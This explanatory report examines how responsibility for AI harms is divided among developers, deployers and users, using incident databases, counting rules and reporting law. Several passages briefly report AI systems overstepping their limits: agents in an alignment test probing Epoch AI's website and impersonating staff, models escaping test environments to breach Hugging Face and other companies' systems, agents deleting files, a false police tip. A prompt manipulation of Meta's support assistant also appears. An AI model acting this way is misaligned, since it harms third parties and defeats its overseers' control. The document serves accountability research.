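# Dividing responsibility for AI harms among developers, deployers and users: what conflict casualty statistics can and cannot contribute

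## What is being divided: unknown culprits, shared causes and kinds of responsibility

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms someone, several parties have usually had a part in it: the firm that built the system, the organisation that deployed it, the person operating it, and often the supplier of a component. Courts, insurers and regulators need ways to decide which parties are responsible, and for how much of the harm. Public records of such harms are incomplete, and many do not name everyone involved. Researchers who count deaths in armed conflicts have long worked with similar records, and have used them to estimate how many people each side killed. Whether their methods can help with AI depends on what is being divided, since people use "responsibility" to mean several different things and "share" to mean at least two.

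### The parties behind one wrong answer

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But Air Canada's policy ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had negligently misled him and awarded him C$650.88 in damages.

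Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision does not establish who built it. Suppose, as is common, that a software firm built it using a larger company's language model. The software firm is then the *developer*, the party that builds an AI system and supplies it under its own name (called a "provider" in European Union law). The larger company is an *upstream supplier*, because its product is a component of another party's system. Air Canada is the *deployer*, the party under whose authority the system was in use when the harm occurred. Moffatt was the *user*, the person operating the system, and also the victim. In other incidents the user does the harm, as when a fraudster has a program imitate the voice of a kidnapped child.

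One firm can hold more than one of these roles. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, discuss a German ruling that made Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results, which Google both built and ran. Other parties fit none of the roles. AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by calling on other software) often depend on tools from outside firms, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act treats those firms neither as providers of AI systems nor as providers of general-purpose models.

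### Cause, blame and liability

"The airline was responsible" could mean that the airline helped cause the harm, deserves blame, or must pay. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate these senses using a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. They add a fourth, role-responsibility, for the duties attached to a position. Role-responsibility matters here mainly because blame and liability usually require that someone failed to meet such a duty.

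To judge causal contribution, Porter and colleagues suggest a test that lawyers call NESS, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. In the hypothetical version of the Air Canada case, one such set might contain the model's tendency to produce fluent but false statements, the developer's failure to tie the answers to the airline's policy page, the airline's decision to run the chatbot without checking it, and Moffatt's question. These four conditions together suffice for the wrong answer, but no three of them do, so all four are causes, including the victim's question. The test separates causes from non-causes, but it does not rank the causes or give each party a percentage share.

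Blameworthiness requires more than having been a cause. On Porter and colleagues' account, a party must also have been able to choose otherwise and to foresee the consequences. To deserve blame, it must also have fallen short of a moral duty or of the care that people can expect from one another. Moffatt helped to cause the loss but bears no blame for it. The upstream supplier might be similarly free of blame if it had plainly warned its customers about false answers, and might be more to blame if it had hidden the problem.

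Under common law, legal liability for AI harms is most likely to arise in negligence. A claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that harm of this type fell within the scope of the duty. Porter and colleagues accordingly list causation as a necessary condition of liability, which is right for negligence but too strong as a general rule. An employer can owe compensation for an employee's wrong, and *What's my role?* (2024), a related paper on safety-critical systems, notes that such vicarious responsibility needs no causal contribution from the party that bears it. Compensation can even be paid without a finding on what caused the harm. According to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), about six in ten awards from the US vaccine injury fund come from settlements, in which the government never decides whether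 a vaccine was the cause.

The three senses of responsibility did not all apply to the same parties after an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Investigators documented engineering failures at Uber, so the causes extended well beyond the safety driver. But only the driver was held criminally liable. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit. Porter and colleagues think the driver was certainly negligent, but they object that the nearest human operator tends to absorb liability and blame that belong partly to others.

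A court can also decide who is liable without establishing what caused the harm. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany ruled on a chatbot that had described two doctors at the cosmetic medicine company Aesthetify as specialists, a title neither of them held. The company said that an outside IT firm had built and trained the chatbot, and argued that nobody could establish whether the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination had produced the answer. The law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court found the company responsible regardless of the data behind the chatbot. The deciding factor was the company's control over the chatbot. After the complaint, Aesthetify had stopped the false answers with an added instruction and a keyword filter, which it could have done before launch. The ruling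 was still open to appeal in June 2026.

### An unknown culprit and a shared cause

Suppose soldiers and guerrillas are both active in a valley, and one side shoots a farmer dead. Witnesses may be too frightened to talk, and a human rights group may have to leave the perpetrator's name blank in its files. But there is still a true answer to which side killed him, and better evidence would reveal it.

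Some AI incidents involve a particular developer and deployer who may never be identified. When a scammer uses a cloned voice to talk a family out of its savings, for example, a particular company's software made the recording and a particular person placed the call. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from media reports. They found that the incidents with no known developer or deployer mostly involved deepfakes, which are synthetic imitations of real people.

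In the case of the misleading chatbot, an investigator could have every contract, every log and all the training data, and could name each party, yet still not know how much each had contributed, because the harm depended on all of them together. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* describes a chain in which one company provides training data, a second trains the base model, a third fine-tunes it, a fourth deploys it and a user causes harm. It also gives the example of a health service's chatbot that answers a neutral question with dangerous medical misinformation. The model should have declined to answer, it was prone to making things up, and somebody had deployed it where errors are dangerous, so no single setting or decision accounts for the result. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a risk may arise only from the way several firms' technologies interact,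 and so may stay hidden until the finished system is in use.

More evidence still helps in such cases, because it can show that a supposed contributor made no difference, or that one party knew of the danger and kept quiet. But turning a full account of the causes into percentages also requires a rule for dividing responsibility, and lawyers and economists have proposed several conflicting ones. A case can also involve both problems. In the voice-cloning fraud, the software's developer is unknown, and identifying it would still leave open how to divide the loss between developer and fraudster.

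Casualty researchers have worked mainly on the unknown culprit. They estimate how many people died in a conflict, where and when they died, and who killed them. They have done this for international criminal tribunals, human rights organisations and truth commissions, which governments set up after a conflict to establish what happened. One of the best-known teams is the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Researchers start with lists of victims that churches, activists and officials compiled under difficult conditions. Merging the lists and deleting duplicates gives only a lower bound on the number of dead, as *Capture-Recapture for Casualty Estimation and Beyond* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sadinle, 2019) explains. The researchers use the overlaps between lists to estimate how many victims are on none of them. In Guatemala, where analysts first applied the technique to a conflict, three sources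 together documented more than 54,000 killings, and the analysts estimated a total of more than 132,000. In Peru, analysts made separate estimates for each perpetrator.

Estimates of war deaths by perpetrator normally assign each death to one side, even when more than one contributed to it. A militia may kill with an army's weapons and on an army's tip, but a table of deaths will usually list the killing under one heading. That simplification is reasonable for many purposes. It is unsuitable when four parties may have contributed to a chatbot's harm, because the dispute is about how to divide responsibility among them.

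Philosophers call the difficulty of shared causes the *problem of many hands*. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson observed that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The usual replies were to blame whoever was at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and defended judging each official personally, by what they caused and willed. In the 1990s Helen Nissenbaum and others applied the problem to computing. The standard example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad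 interface and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and perhaps none would have been fatal without the others. That makes it hard to single out a culprit, but it does not show that everyone was innocent, since many of those involved could have acted differently.

### A share of many harms and a share of one harm

"The guerrillas were responsible for 40% of the deaths" describes a population of deaths, while "The developer bears 40% of the fault for this death" describes a single event. Because the two sentences look alike, readers can easily mistake the first kind of figure for evidence of the second.

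An invented example shows why that fails. In one year, 100 customers lose money to misleading chatbots, and each loss is the fault of the developer, the deployer or both. Someone who knew everything could add up the developer's fault across all the cases and find that it came to 40% of the total. Very different histories produce that figure:

| How the 100 harms arose | Developer's share of all the fault | Developer's share in one customer's case |
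|---|---|---|
| The developer alone was at fault in 40, the deployer alone in 60 | 40% | 100% or 0% |
| Both were at fault in every case, divided 40 to 60 | 40% | 40% |
| The developer alone was at fault in 20; both were in the other 80, divided 25 to 75 | 40% | 100% or 25% |

Let *s*ᵢ be the developer's share of the fault in case *i*, a number between 0 and 1. The population share is the average of all the *s*ᵢ, and the individual values cannot be worked out from it. A narrower group, such as the customers of one airline using one model, gives a more relevant average. But that average matches each individual case only if all the harms in the group came about in the same way, and counting them cannot establish that.

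People who compile casualty tables normally assume that every *s*ᵢ is 0 or 1. On that assumption, if we pick a victim at random from the list and know nothing else about them, there is a 40% chance that the guerrillas killed them. This doesn't mean that the guerrillas were 40% guilty of that killing and the army 60%.

The people who compile real records may also write down one name where several parties contributed, so a count partly measures the compilers' habits. *German Court Holds Doctors Liable for AI Chatbot's False Medical Claims* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, identifies the two doctors as the liable parties in its headline. But the defendant was their company, as the law firm CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) records, and the outside IT firm was not a party to the case.

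Percentages for a single harm must come from another source, such as juries in some American courts. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) had mock jurors divide the fault for invented incidents among the AI system, its deployer, the user and the victim. In 97 of 389 usable records (24.9%), the juror gave some fault to the AI system, which can neither pay nor stand trial. One juror who gave it 20% in a case about a leaked manuscript explained that it was "up to the deployer to teach it that". In a second phase, participants reassigned the system's share, and victims or users received more of it than if it had been split in proportion to the other parties' original shares.

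Judgments of cause similarly depend on which parties are considered. Carro (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found that people judged a developer highly causal even when it was far back in the chain of events, and that this lowered the causal role they gave the human user but left the AI system's role unchanged. A party's percentage share of a harm therefore depends partly on which other parties are included in the division.

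## How AI incident databases record who was involved

Researchers who study AI incidents draw mainly on three public databases: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies), and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. None of them records what percentage of the responsibility each party bears. At most, an entry lists parties under headings such as "developer" and "deployer". Researchers have to calculate a company's share of AI incidents from those headings, and the result depends on how the editors define each role and how the researchers treat incidents with several parties.

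### What an entry contains

An AIID entry begins when someone submits a source document, usually a news article, through a web form. If the database already has a record of the event, an editor attaches the article to it. Otherwise, the editor writes a new record with a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), the editors' manual, requires that the harm or near harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors normally add a later lawsuit or recall to the original record. They do not rule on whether the allegations are true, so the role fields are headed "alleged developer", "alleged deployer" and "alleged harmed or nearly harmed parties". A fourth field lists the systems involved.

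The first two roles are broad. A developer is anyone who built, trained, supplied or materially produced the technology. In the hypothetical version of the Air Canada case, the software firm that made the chatbot and the company that supplied its language model would both be developers. A deployer is anyone who "selected, operated, implemented, authorized, or intentionally used" the system. Atherton and McGregor's examples include attackers and ordinary users as well as employers and schools. An earlier edition of the manual, which Richards and colleagues worked from, defined the deployer as the party responsible for the system once it was in use. That definition fits a company better than a hacker, though some records already listed an "unknown hacker" as deployer.

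The same kind of person can appear in different fields of an incident database. According to the AI Incident Database's *ai agent system developers* page, editors entered "AI agent system users" as the deployer in an incident in which a coding agent reportedly deleted about 48,000 project files. They entered the same group as a harmed party in two similar incidents, in which agents reportedly deleted a startup founder's files and an engineer's database.

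Two other conventions affect counts of entries. Where possible, editors list both a named company and a general class, so one developer may appear twice in the developer field. Atherton and McGregor also tell editors not to add routine "unknown" tags, so an empty field may mean either that nobody knows who the developer was or that no editor has looked.

The AIAAIC Repository works in much the same way. Members of the public submit incidents, editors review them, and the evidence comes mostly from news and trade media. It also has developer and deployer fields. Richards and colleagues considered the core data of the two databases similar and chose the AIID because its structure was better suited to analysis.

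The OECD monitor uses software for work that editors do in the other two databases. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service groups the world's news articles into events, and language models then classify each AI-related event as an incident (harm occurred), a hazard (harm could plausibly have occurred) or neither. Another model reads three articles about the event from different outlets and writes the title, the summary and details such as the type of harm, its severity, the country and the groups affected. The description of these details includes no field for a developer or deployer, so a researcher has to look for those roles in the summary or the articles.

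The OECD's software writes the summary when it creates an entry and adds articles for only four days after the event. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event. Journalists often need more than four days to find out whose model was inside a company's product, so the original entry may never include that information.

### Developers and deployers in 962 incidents

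Richards and colleagues used the AIID's role fields to study what happened after incidents. They downloaded the database in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They sorted the incidents by whether the developer and deployer were known and whether the two were the same party, and read each description to classify who had been harmed.

The developer and deployer were both known in 71.5% of the incidents, and in almost 45% of all incidents they were the same organisation. Only one was known in about 19%, and neither in 9.4%. Of the incidents with neither known, 80% involved deepfakes. Large technology companies appeared as developer or deployer in 35% of all incidents, and in 68% of those where one organisation held both roles. The developer was harder to identify when a system harmed people who had not chosen to use it, such as job applicants. In those incidents, the developer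 was a third party in 25% of cases and unidentifiable in 32%. Because news coverage largely determines what enters the AIID, these percentages describe the database and not AI harms in general.

Richards and colleagues concluded that accountability was no more likely when a responsible party could be identified. They looked at the 48 incidents with at least one report that editors had tagged as a response. Incidents in which one organisation was both developer and deployer made up 33% of this group, compared with 45% of the whole database, while those with neither party known made up 29%, compared with 9.4%.

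That comparison is weaker than it looks because the editors created the tag for official statements by developers and deployers but came to use it for almost any reaction. In one incident, pupils at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of their classmates, and the 21 tagged responses recorded the actions of parents, the school, police and legislators. Nobody had identified a developer or deployer who could have responded. The 29% thus shows that anonymous deepfakes provoked public demands for action, but it is little evidence of whether the people behind them were held accountable. The groups are also small, since 29% of 48 is about 14 incidents.

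A simpler count better supports the conclusion. Of the 163 reports tagged as responses, only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. Some of the others quoted companies blaming their suppliers or customers. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing articles by invented authors, its publisher said an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. When a sepsis-prediction algorithm made far more errors in one hospital than advertised, its developer pointed out that customers could adjust the model themselves. In both cases the database could record the parties correctly without settling the dispute between them.

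Richards and colleagues also found that large technology companies sometimes responded to incidents involving chatbots they ran themselves, but never to those in which other businesses had deployed their language models in similar chatbots. They suggest that third-party deployment may have made it harder to hold the model's developer to account. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but there were too few responses of any kind to support it strongly.

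### Merging the databases and recoding the roles

In November 2026, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues published a much larger study, *Whose Risks Count?*, which examined whether companies had warned their investors about the kinds of harm that their AI systems went on to cause. They needed a single list of incidents with the responsible companies correctly identified, so they combined all three databases into a list of 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the AIID and AIAAIC, and 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor.

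The merging went in stages:

1. The researchers joined records that shared an AIID number or a link to the same article.
2. For OECD events that neither of the other databases covered, a language model discarded those in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part.
3. Software gathered the remaining records into clusters if their dates were within 45 days of each other and their titles and summaries used similar words.
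4. A language model divided each cluster into separate incidents.
5. The model then compared likely duplicates pair by pair. If it judged two records to be the same incident, two more runs checked the pair without seeing the first verdict, and the majority decided.

When in doubt, the model had to keep records separate, because leaving a duplicate was considered better than losing an incident by merging it with a different one. This is sensible for a study that looks up each incident individually, but the total of 9,001 probably includes some duplicates. If the press writes about one company more than others, duplicates could inflate that company's share.

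Allmendinger and colleagues then reassigned the developer and deployer roles from the underlying articles instead of using the databases' labels. In their main example, from April 2026, hackers persuaded Meta's AI support assistant to give them control of other people's Instagram accounts, including that of the former Obama White House. The AIID listed the hackers as deployers alongside Meta, which was correct under its own definition because the hackers had intentionally used the system. The researchers used the definitions in the EU's AI Act, under which a deployer uses a system "under its authority", and the hackers had no authority over Meta's assistant. They coded Meta as both provider (the Act's word for developer) and deployer.

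Their codebook has separate entries for the deployer, the provider and the upstream provider, meaning the supplier of the component that failed or through which the harm came about. It treats misuse as another question. The coder decides whether someone used the system against its intended purpose and, if so, whether that was the deployer, a user or a third party such as an attacker. The differences from the AIID are greatest for people who are not companies:

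| Party | Atherton and McGregor (AIID) | Allmendinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Firm selling a finished system under its own name | Developer | Provider |
| Supplier of the language model inside it | Developer | Upstream provider |
| Attacker who tricks another organisation's chatbot | Can be a deployer | Third-party misuser |
| Fraudster who clones a voice for money | Can be a deployer | Deployer |
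| Private person who makes a deepfake to harass someone | Can be a deployer | No deployer; "personal use" |
| Outside researcher testing a product already on sale | Can be a deployer | Deployer |

Two language models did the coding. The larger one, Claude Opus 5.5, coded every incident and had to support each label with a quotation from the record or its articles. The smaller one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a tenth of them. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

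κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the proportion of cases on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the proportion expected by chance. If two coders agree on 90% of cases and would be expected to agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

Over three runs, agreement between the two models (kappa) was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers but 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers. The gap is unsurprising, because a product usually carries its maker's name, whereas identifying the deployer requires a coder to work out who was in control when the harm occurred. The larger model reached a kappa of 0.92 against a human coder on 100 incidents. That figure pools all the labels, so it does not show how well the model identified deployers, the hardest role to label. Two models from the same company may also make the same mistakes, in which case their agreement overstates their accuracy.

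Coders cannot record a company's name if the news articles don't give it. Of 3,828 incidents involving malicious use, 1,706 (45%) had no named provider or deployer. Allmendinger and colleagues left upstream providers, which supply components, out of their main analysis, which matched 1,901 incidents to companies' filings. Including these providers as a check added only 53 incidents. Upstream providers may be involved more often than this suggests, because the check covered only companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, the SEC. It therefore left out OpenAI, which appeared in more of the incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent. News reports may also describe a company's chatbot without mentioning whose model it runs on.

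### A safety test that reached another organisation's website

Sometimes the roles are unclear even when the organisations involved are known. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October 2026 that involved a company called Trajectory Labs. During an outside evaluation of AI alignment (whether AI systems act as people intend), AI agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, and impersonated staff. They did not gain access to private data.

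A coder would first have to decide whether this was an incident. The codebook by Allmendinger and colleagues requires actual harm, which the coder would have to find in something other than stolen data, perhaps in the impersonation. The AIID also accepts near harm if something independent of the AI system prevented the damage. Epoch AI's own security would meet that condition if it stopped the agents.

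If the event does count, the codebook treats an outside party that tests a system already on the market as its deployer, and a provider that tests its own system before release as both provider and deployer. So if the agents were a product on general sale, Trajectory Labs would be the deployer and the product's maker would be the provider. If Trajectory Labs had built the agents itself around another company's model, it might also count as the provider, and the other company would become the upstream provider. These rules don't cover an outside firm testing an unreleased model. The coder would have to go back to the general definition and determine whose authority the agents were running under, which might depend on the contract between the two companies. Epoch AI is the affected party in all of these cases.

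The number of incidents is also unclear. The codebook combines records of one continuous episode by the same system and party, but not records of separate occurrences, so three events in one evaluation could reasonably count as one incident or three.

### Counting the same ten incidents in three ways

Suppose every role is known and undisputed. Firm A built the AI system involved in ten incidents and deployed it in four of them. Six other firms deployed it in one each. What share of the incidents should be attributed to Firm A?

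| Counting rule | Firm A's share | Share of each other firm | Sum of all shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every role counts in full | 100% | 10% | 160% |
| Each incident is split equally among its parties | 70% | 5% | 100% |
| Only deployers count | 40% | 10% | 100% |

Under the first rule, Firm A's share is 100% because it took part in all ten incidents. The shares add up to more than 100% because six of the incidents count twice. Under the second rule, Firm A gets all four incidents in which it was alone and half of each of the other six, or 4 + 3 = 7 out of ten. Under the third rule, it gets only the four that it deployed.

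All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first shows how often Firm A's technology was involved, which a regulator deciding whom to inspect might want to know. The third shows how often Firm A was running the system when something went wrong. The second is the easiest to misread because its shares add up to 100%, so they look like a division of blame, even though the halves come only from the arithmetic.

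Allmendinger and colleagues used a version of the third rule to report results by company. They assigned each incident to its deployers, or to its providers if no deployer was identified, and split it equally if this left several companies. In the example, this gives Firm A 40%. If news reports had not named the six other deployers, all six incidents would be assigned to Firm A as provider, and its share would rise to 100% without any change in its conduct. If three of the six were unnamed, its share would be 70%.

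The rule also assigns incidents involving the same model differently depending on who uses it. In November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot sent a threatening message to a student who was using it for homework. Private use does not make a person a deployer, so the rule assigned the incident to Alphabet as provider. If a tutoring company had offered the student the same model within its own product, the rule would have assigned the whole incident to that company as deployer.

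Outside testing complicates this further. When researchers at Stanford showed that speech recognition systems from five large companies made more errors with Black speakers, the researchers counted as the deployers under the codebook. A deployer-first rule, applied literally, would assign the problem to the people who discovered it. The study presumably avoids this because it links incidents only to companies registered with the SEC, so each of the five providers gets a fifth. A count that included every kind of organisation would need an explicit exception for outside testers, and so would one that included the test on Epoch AI's website.

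For its main question, the study used a more inclusive rule, counting an incident's type of risk as disclosed if at least one of the companies involved had mentioned it to investors. Companies had disclosed the risk beforehand in 58% of incidents where they only provided the system, 38% where they both provided and deployed it, and 24% where they only deployed it. Different companies tend to hold these roles, so the gap may have more to do with the companies than with the roles. Even so, a coder can change these percentages by assigning a company a different role.

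All these rules give each incident the same weight, although one entry can cover a single victim or thousands. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AIID for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and used a language model to estimate how many such conversations each entry represented. Two entries from 2024 represented two conversations, while twelve from 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few summarised warnings or company statistics about large numbers of users.

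Counting people harmed instead of incidents can change a company's share more than the choice of counting rule does. Suppose Firm A deployed the system in four of ten incidents. If one of the other six incidents harmed 91 people and the remaining nine harmed one person each, Firm A deployed the system in 40% of the incidents, but those incidents account for four of the 100 people harmed.

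## Which AI harms are recorded and which are missed

Any count of the entries in an incident database covers only the harms that reached it. A harm usually gets there in six steps. Someone notices it, connects it to an AI system and reports it to a journalist, a court or an official. A news outlet then publishes the story, a person or program submits it to a database, and the database accepts it.

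A harm's chance of passing all six steps is the product of its chances at each step, so modest differences between companies multiply. Suppose harms involving a famous company have an 80% chance of passing each step, and those involving an obscure company have a 50% chance. The database would then record about 26% of the famous company's harms (0.8⁶) but only 1.6% of the obscure company's (0.5⁶). If both companies had caused the same number of harms, the famous one would have about 17 times as many entries.

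### From the harm to the database

A customer notices a chatbot's insult at once, but a job applicant whom a program wrongly rejects may never find out. Companies can also overlook what their own systems do. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts how a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, which the company did not detect until late September. Anthropic was running that model itself, whereas a developer that releases a model for anyone to download has much less chance of seeing what goes wrong, a problem that Matias and Zhang (2026) raise in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. Only the deployer, the user or the victim is likely to notice harm from such a model.

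For a harm to be recorded as an AI harm, the person who notices it must also realise that AI was involved. That is easy with a chatbot but hard with a risk score inside a bank's software. Records therefore over-represent harms from products that companies sell as AI, and they miss the role of component suppliers, whom victims seldom deal with.

The company that built or ran the system often knows most about what happened, but rarely reports it. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had reported only 33 of 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their filings to the US securities regulator. An earlier study by Chincholikar and Chawla put the figure at 1.3%. Both counts leave out other channels, such as the accounts OpenAI and Anthropic published of their own incidents in 2026, so the true rate of self-reporting is higher. Even so, the databases depend heavily on reports from victims, outside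 researchers and journalists.

Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the databases miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies because they rely on media coverage. The researchers list this as a limitation but do not measure it. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the study's 1,901 incidents. Media coverage may not fully explain that share, because these companies also have enormous numbers of users and the 1,901 incidents include only companies that file with the regulator. The same five companies' incidents make up about 16% of the full list of 9,001.

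Journalists can also expose incidents that companies have kept quiet. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during an outside laboratory's test, and Google waited nearly two months to tell the public. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

The AIID and AIAAIC also depend on people submitting published stories. About two-thirds of the incidents in the merged list came only from the OECD's automatic monitor. Some of those may be duplicates or events that human editors would have rejected, but the figure suggests that many published stories never get submitted. People probably submit a larger share of the incidents involving companies that researchers and campaigners watch closely.

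The databases' rules for accepting a story favour harms with a date and an identifiable victim, so harms spread thinly over society are less likely to qualify. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and this harm became an entry, perhaps because the outlets that lost readers could be identified. A slow decline in the reliability of online information has no clear date or identifiable victim.

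The evidence is firmer that companies leave such harms out of their filings. Allmendinger and colleagues looked at 169 incidents that had damaged the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. The companies' filings mentioned the relevant type of risk in only 2% of these incidents, compared with 67% of cases in which a system had failed, made errors or come under attack. The researchers attribute this to companies disclosing what could cost them money, since damage to society at large rarely gives any one person a claim. All 169 incidents were already in a database, however, so the result cannot show how many similar harms the databases missed.

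### The fear of lawsuits

In 2018 Sean McGregor began the work that became the AI Incident Database, hoping that companies and governments would collect and share their own records. They mostly have not. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) argues that companies fear creating evidence against themselves. Someone who sues a company for damages must prove a harm and can demand relevant documents, so a frank record of what the company's AI system did, and why, may help the claimant prove the case.

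He thinks the risk is growing because courts have begun to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome. Many companies do collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes, but they avoid calling them harms or incidents.

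McGregor thinks governments have held back from listing AI harms for a related reason. Most people accept that a government list of security flaws helps companies as well as the public, but a list of harms could increase the liability of powerful firms, so it is much harder to establish politically. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had to fight for its authority to publish data on dangerous products, and opponents still contest that authority.

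The argument is plausible, but the low rate of self-reporting doesn't prove it. Securities law requires companies to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a single incident may be too small to matter to a company the size of Amazon or Apple. Legal risk can also lead companies to disclose more, because they may be liable for misleading investors.

The filings suggest that companies face both pressures. A general warning helps to protect a company against claims by its investors, while a detailed account of an incident might help a victim to sue it. Companies often warn that their AI might fail, but Allmendinger and colleagues found that only 23 of the 1,901 incidents (1%) led a company to revise its warning to mention the technology, product or harm involved. Meta, for example, added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already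 materialised.

McGregor recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers translate them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. He advises governments to start with security incidents, where reporting is already established, and move on to other harms once they have the capacity. He also welcomes the voluntary starting points in H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 that would define types of AI incident and open a path to federal reporting.

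These measures could prevent harm, but they would do little to show outsiders who was responsible for it. Internal records would stay inside the company. A government collection of security incidents would include AI agents that broke into computer systems, but not a chatbot that misinformed a bereaved passenger. It would therefore make the developers of agents more visible without doing the same for businesses that deploy error-prone chatbots.

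### The case for compulsory reports and outside investigators

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped the test environment of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the breach and allowed an outside investigation. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI, uses the case to argue for stronger duties. Kara says that the voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. The public learned of this and similar incidents only because AI companies, breached companies, government evaluators or independent researchers chose to reveal them.

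Kara recommends compulsory reporting of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine the most serious cases. Developers would have to preserve specified data, make it easier to establish whose agent took an action, and show that they had fixed the fault. The brief also proposes trials of "safe harbours", which would give a company some legal protection if it reported early and candidly.

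Kara therefore accepts that companies have reasons to keep quiet. Kara and McGregor disagree mainly over whether governments should start with compulsion or with areas where companies are already willing to cooperate. OpenAI's conduct in Australia supports Kara. After discovering that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

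Even when the law requires companies to report incidents, they still have a motive to stay silent, especially if they decide for themselves which incidents are serious enough to report. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's new law gives some parties a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend reducing the cost of filing reports, setting strong standards on conflicts of interest, and extending reporting to the whole supply chain. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed combining compulsory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. This would let victims report harms that neither the developer nor the deployer had noticed.

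Independent investigation would probably do more than the other proposals to clarify who was responsible. A company that writes its own report can emphasise a customer's mistake and leave out its own without saying anything false. An outside investigator with access to the logs could check for mistakes by both. But investigators would examine only the most serious cases, so they would improve a few records and have little effect on which other harms are recorded.

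### Who must report in December 2026

By July 2025 only China and the European Union had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Several American states have since passed laws of their own. The table shows the main European and American rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What, and how quickly | Status |
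|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national market surveillance authorities | Serious incidents, promptly | Originally due to apply from August 2026 |
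| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers (those building the most advanced models), to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to the state | Essentially the same incidents as in California, within 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
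| White House task force's demand | AI developers, to the federal government | Security incidents involving their models, immediately | Announced in October 2026, with no stated penalties |

An Illinois law, SB 315, will take effect at the same time as New York's and has the same 72-hour limit. The date for Article 73 is less certain. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 gave it as August 2026, but the Commission later proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

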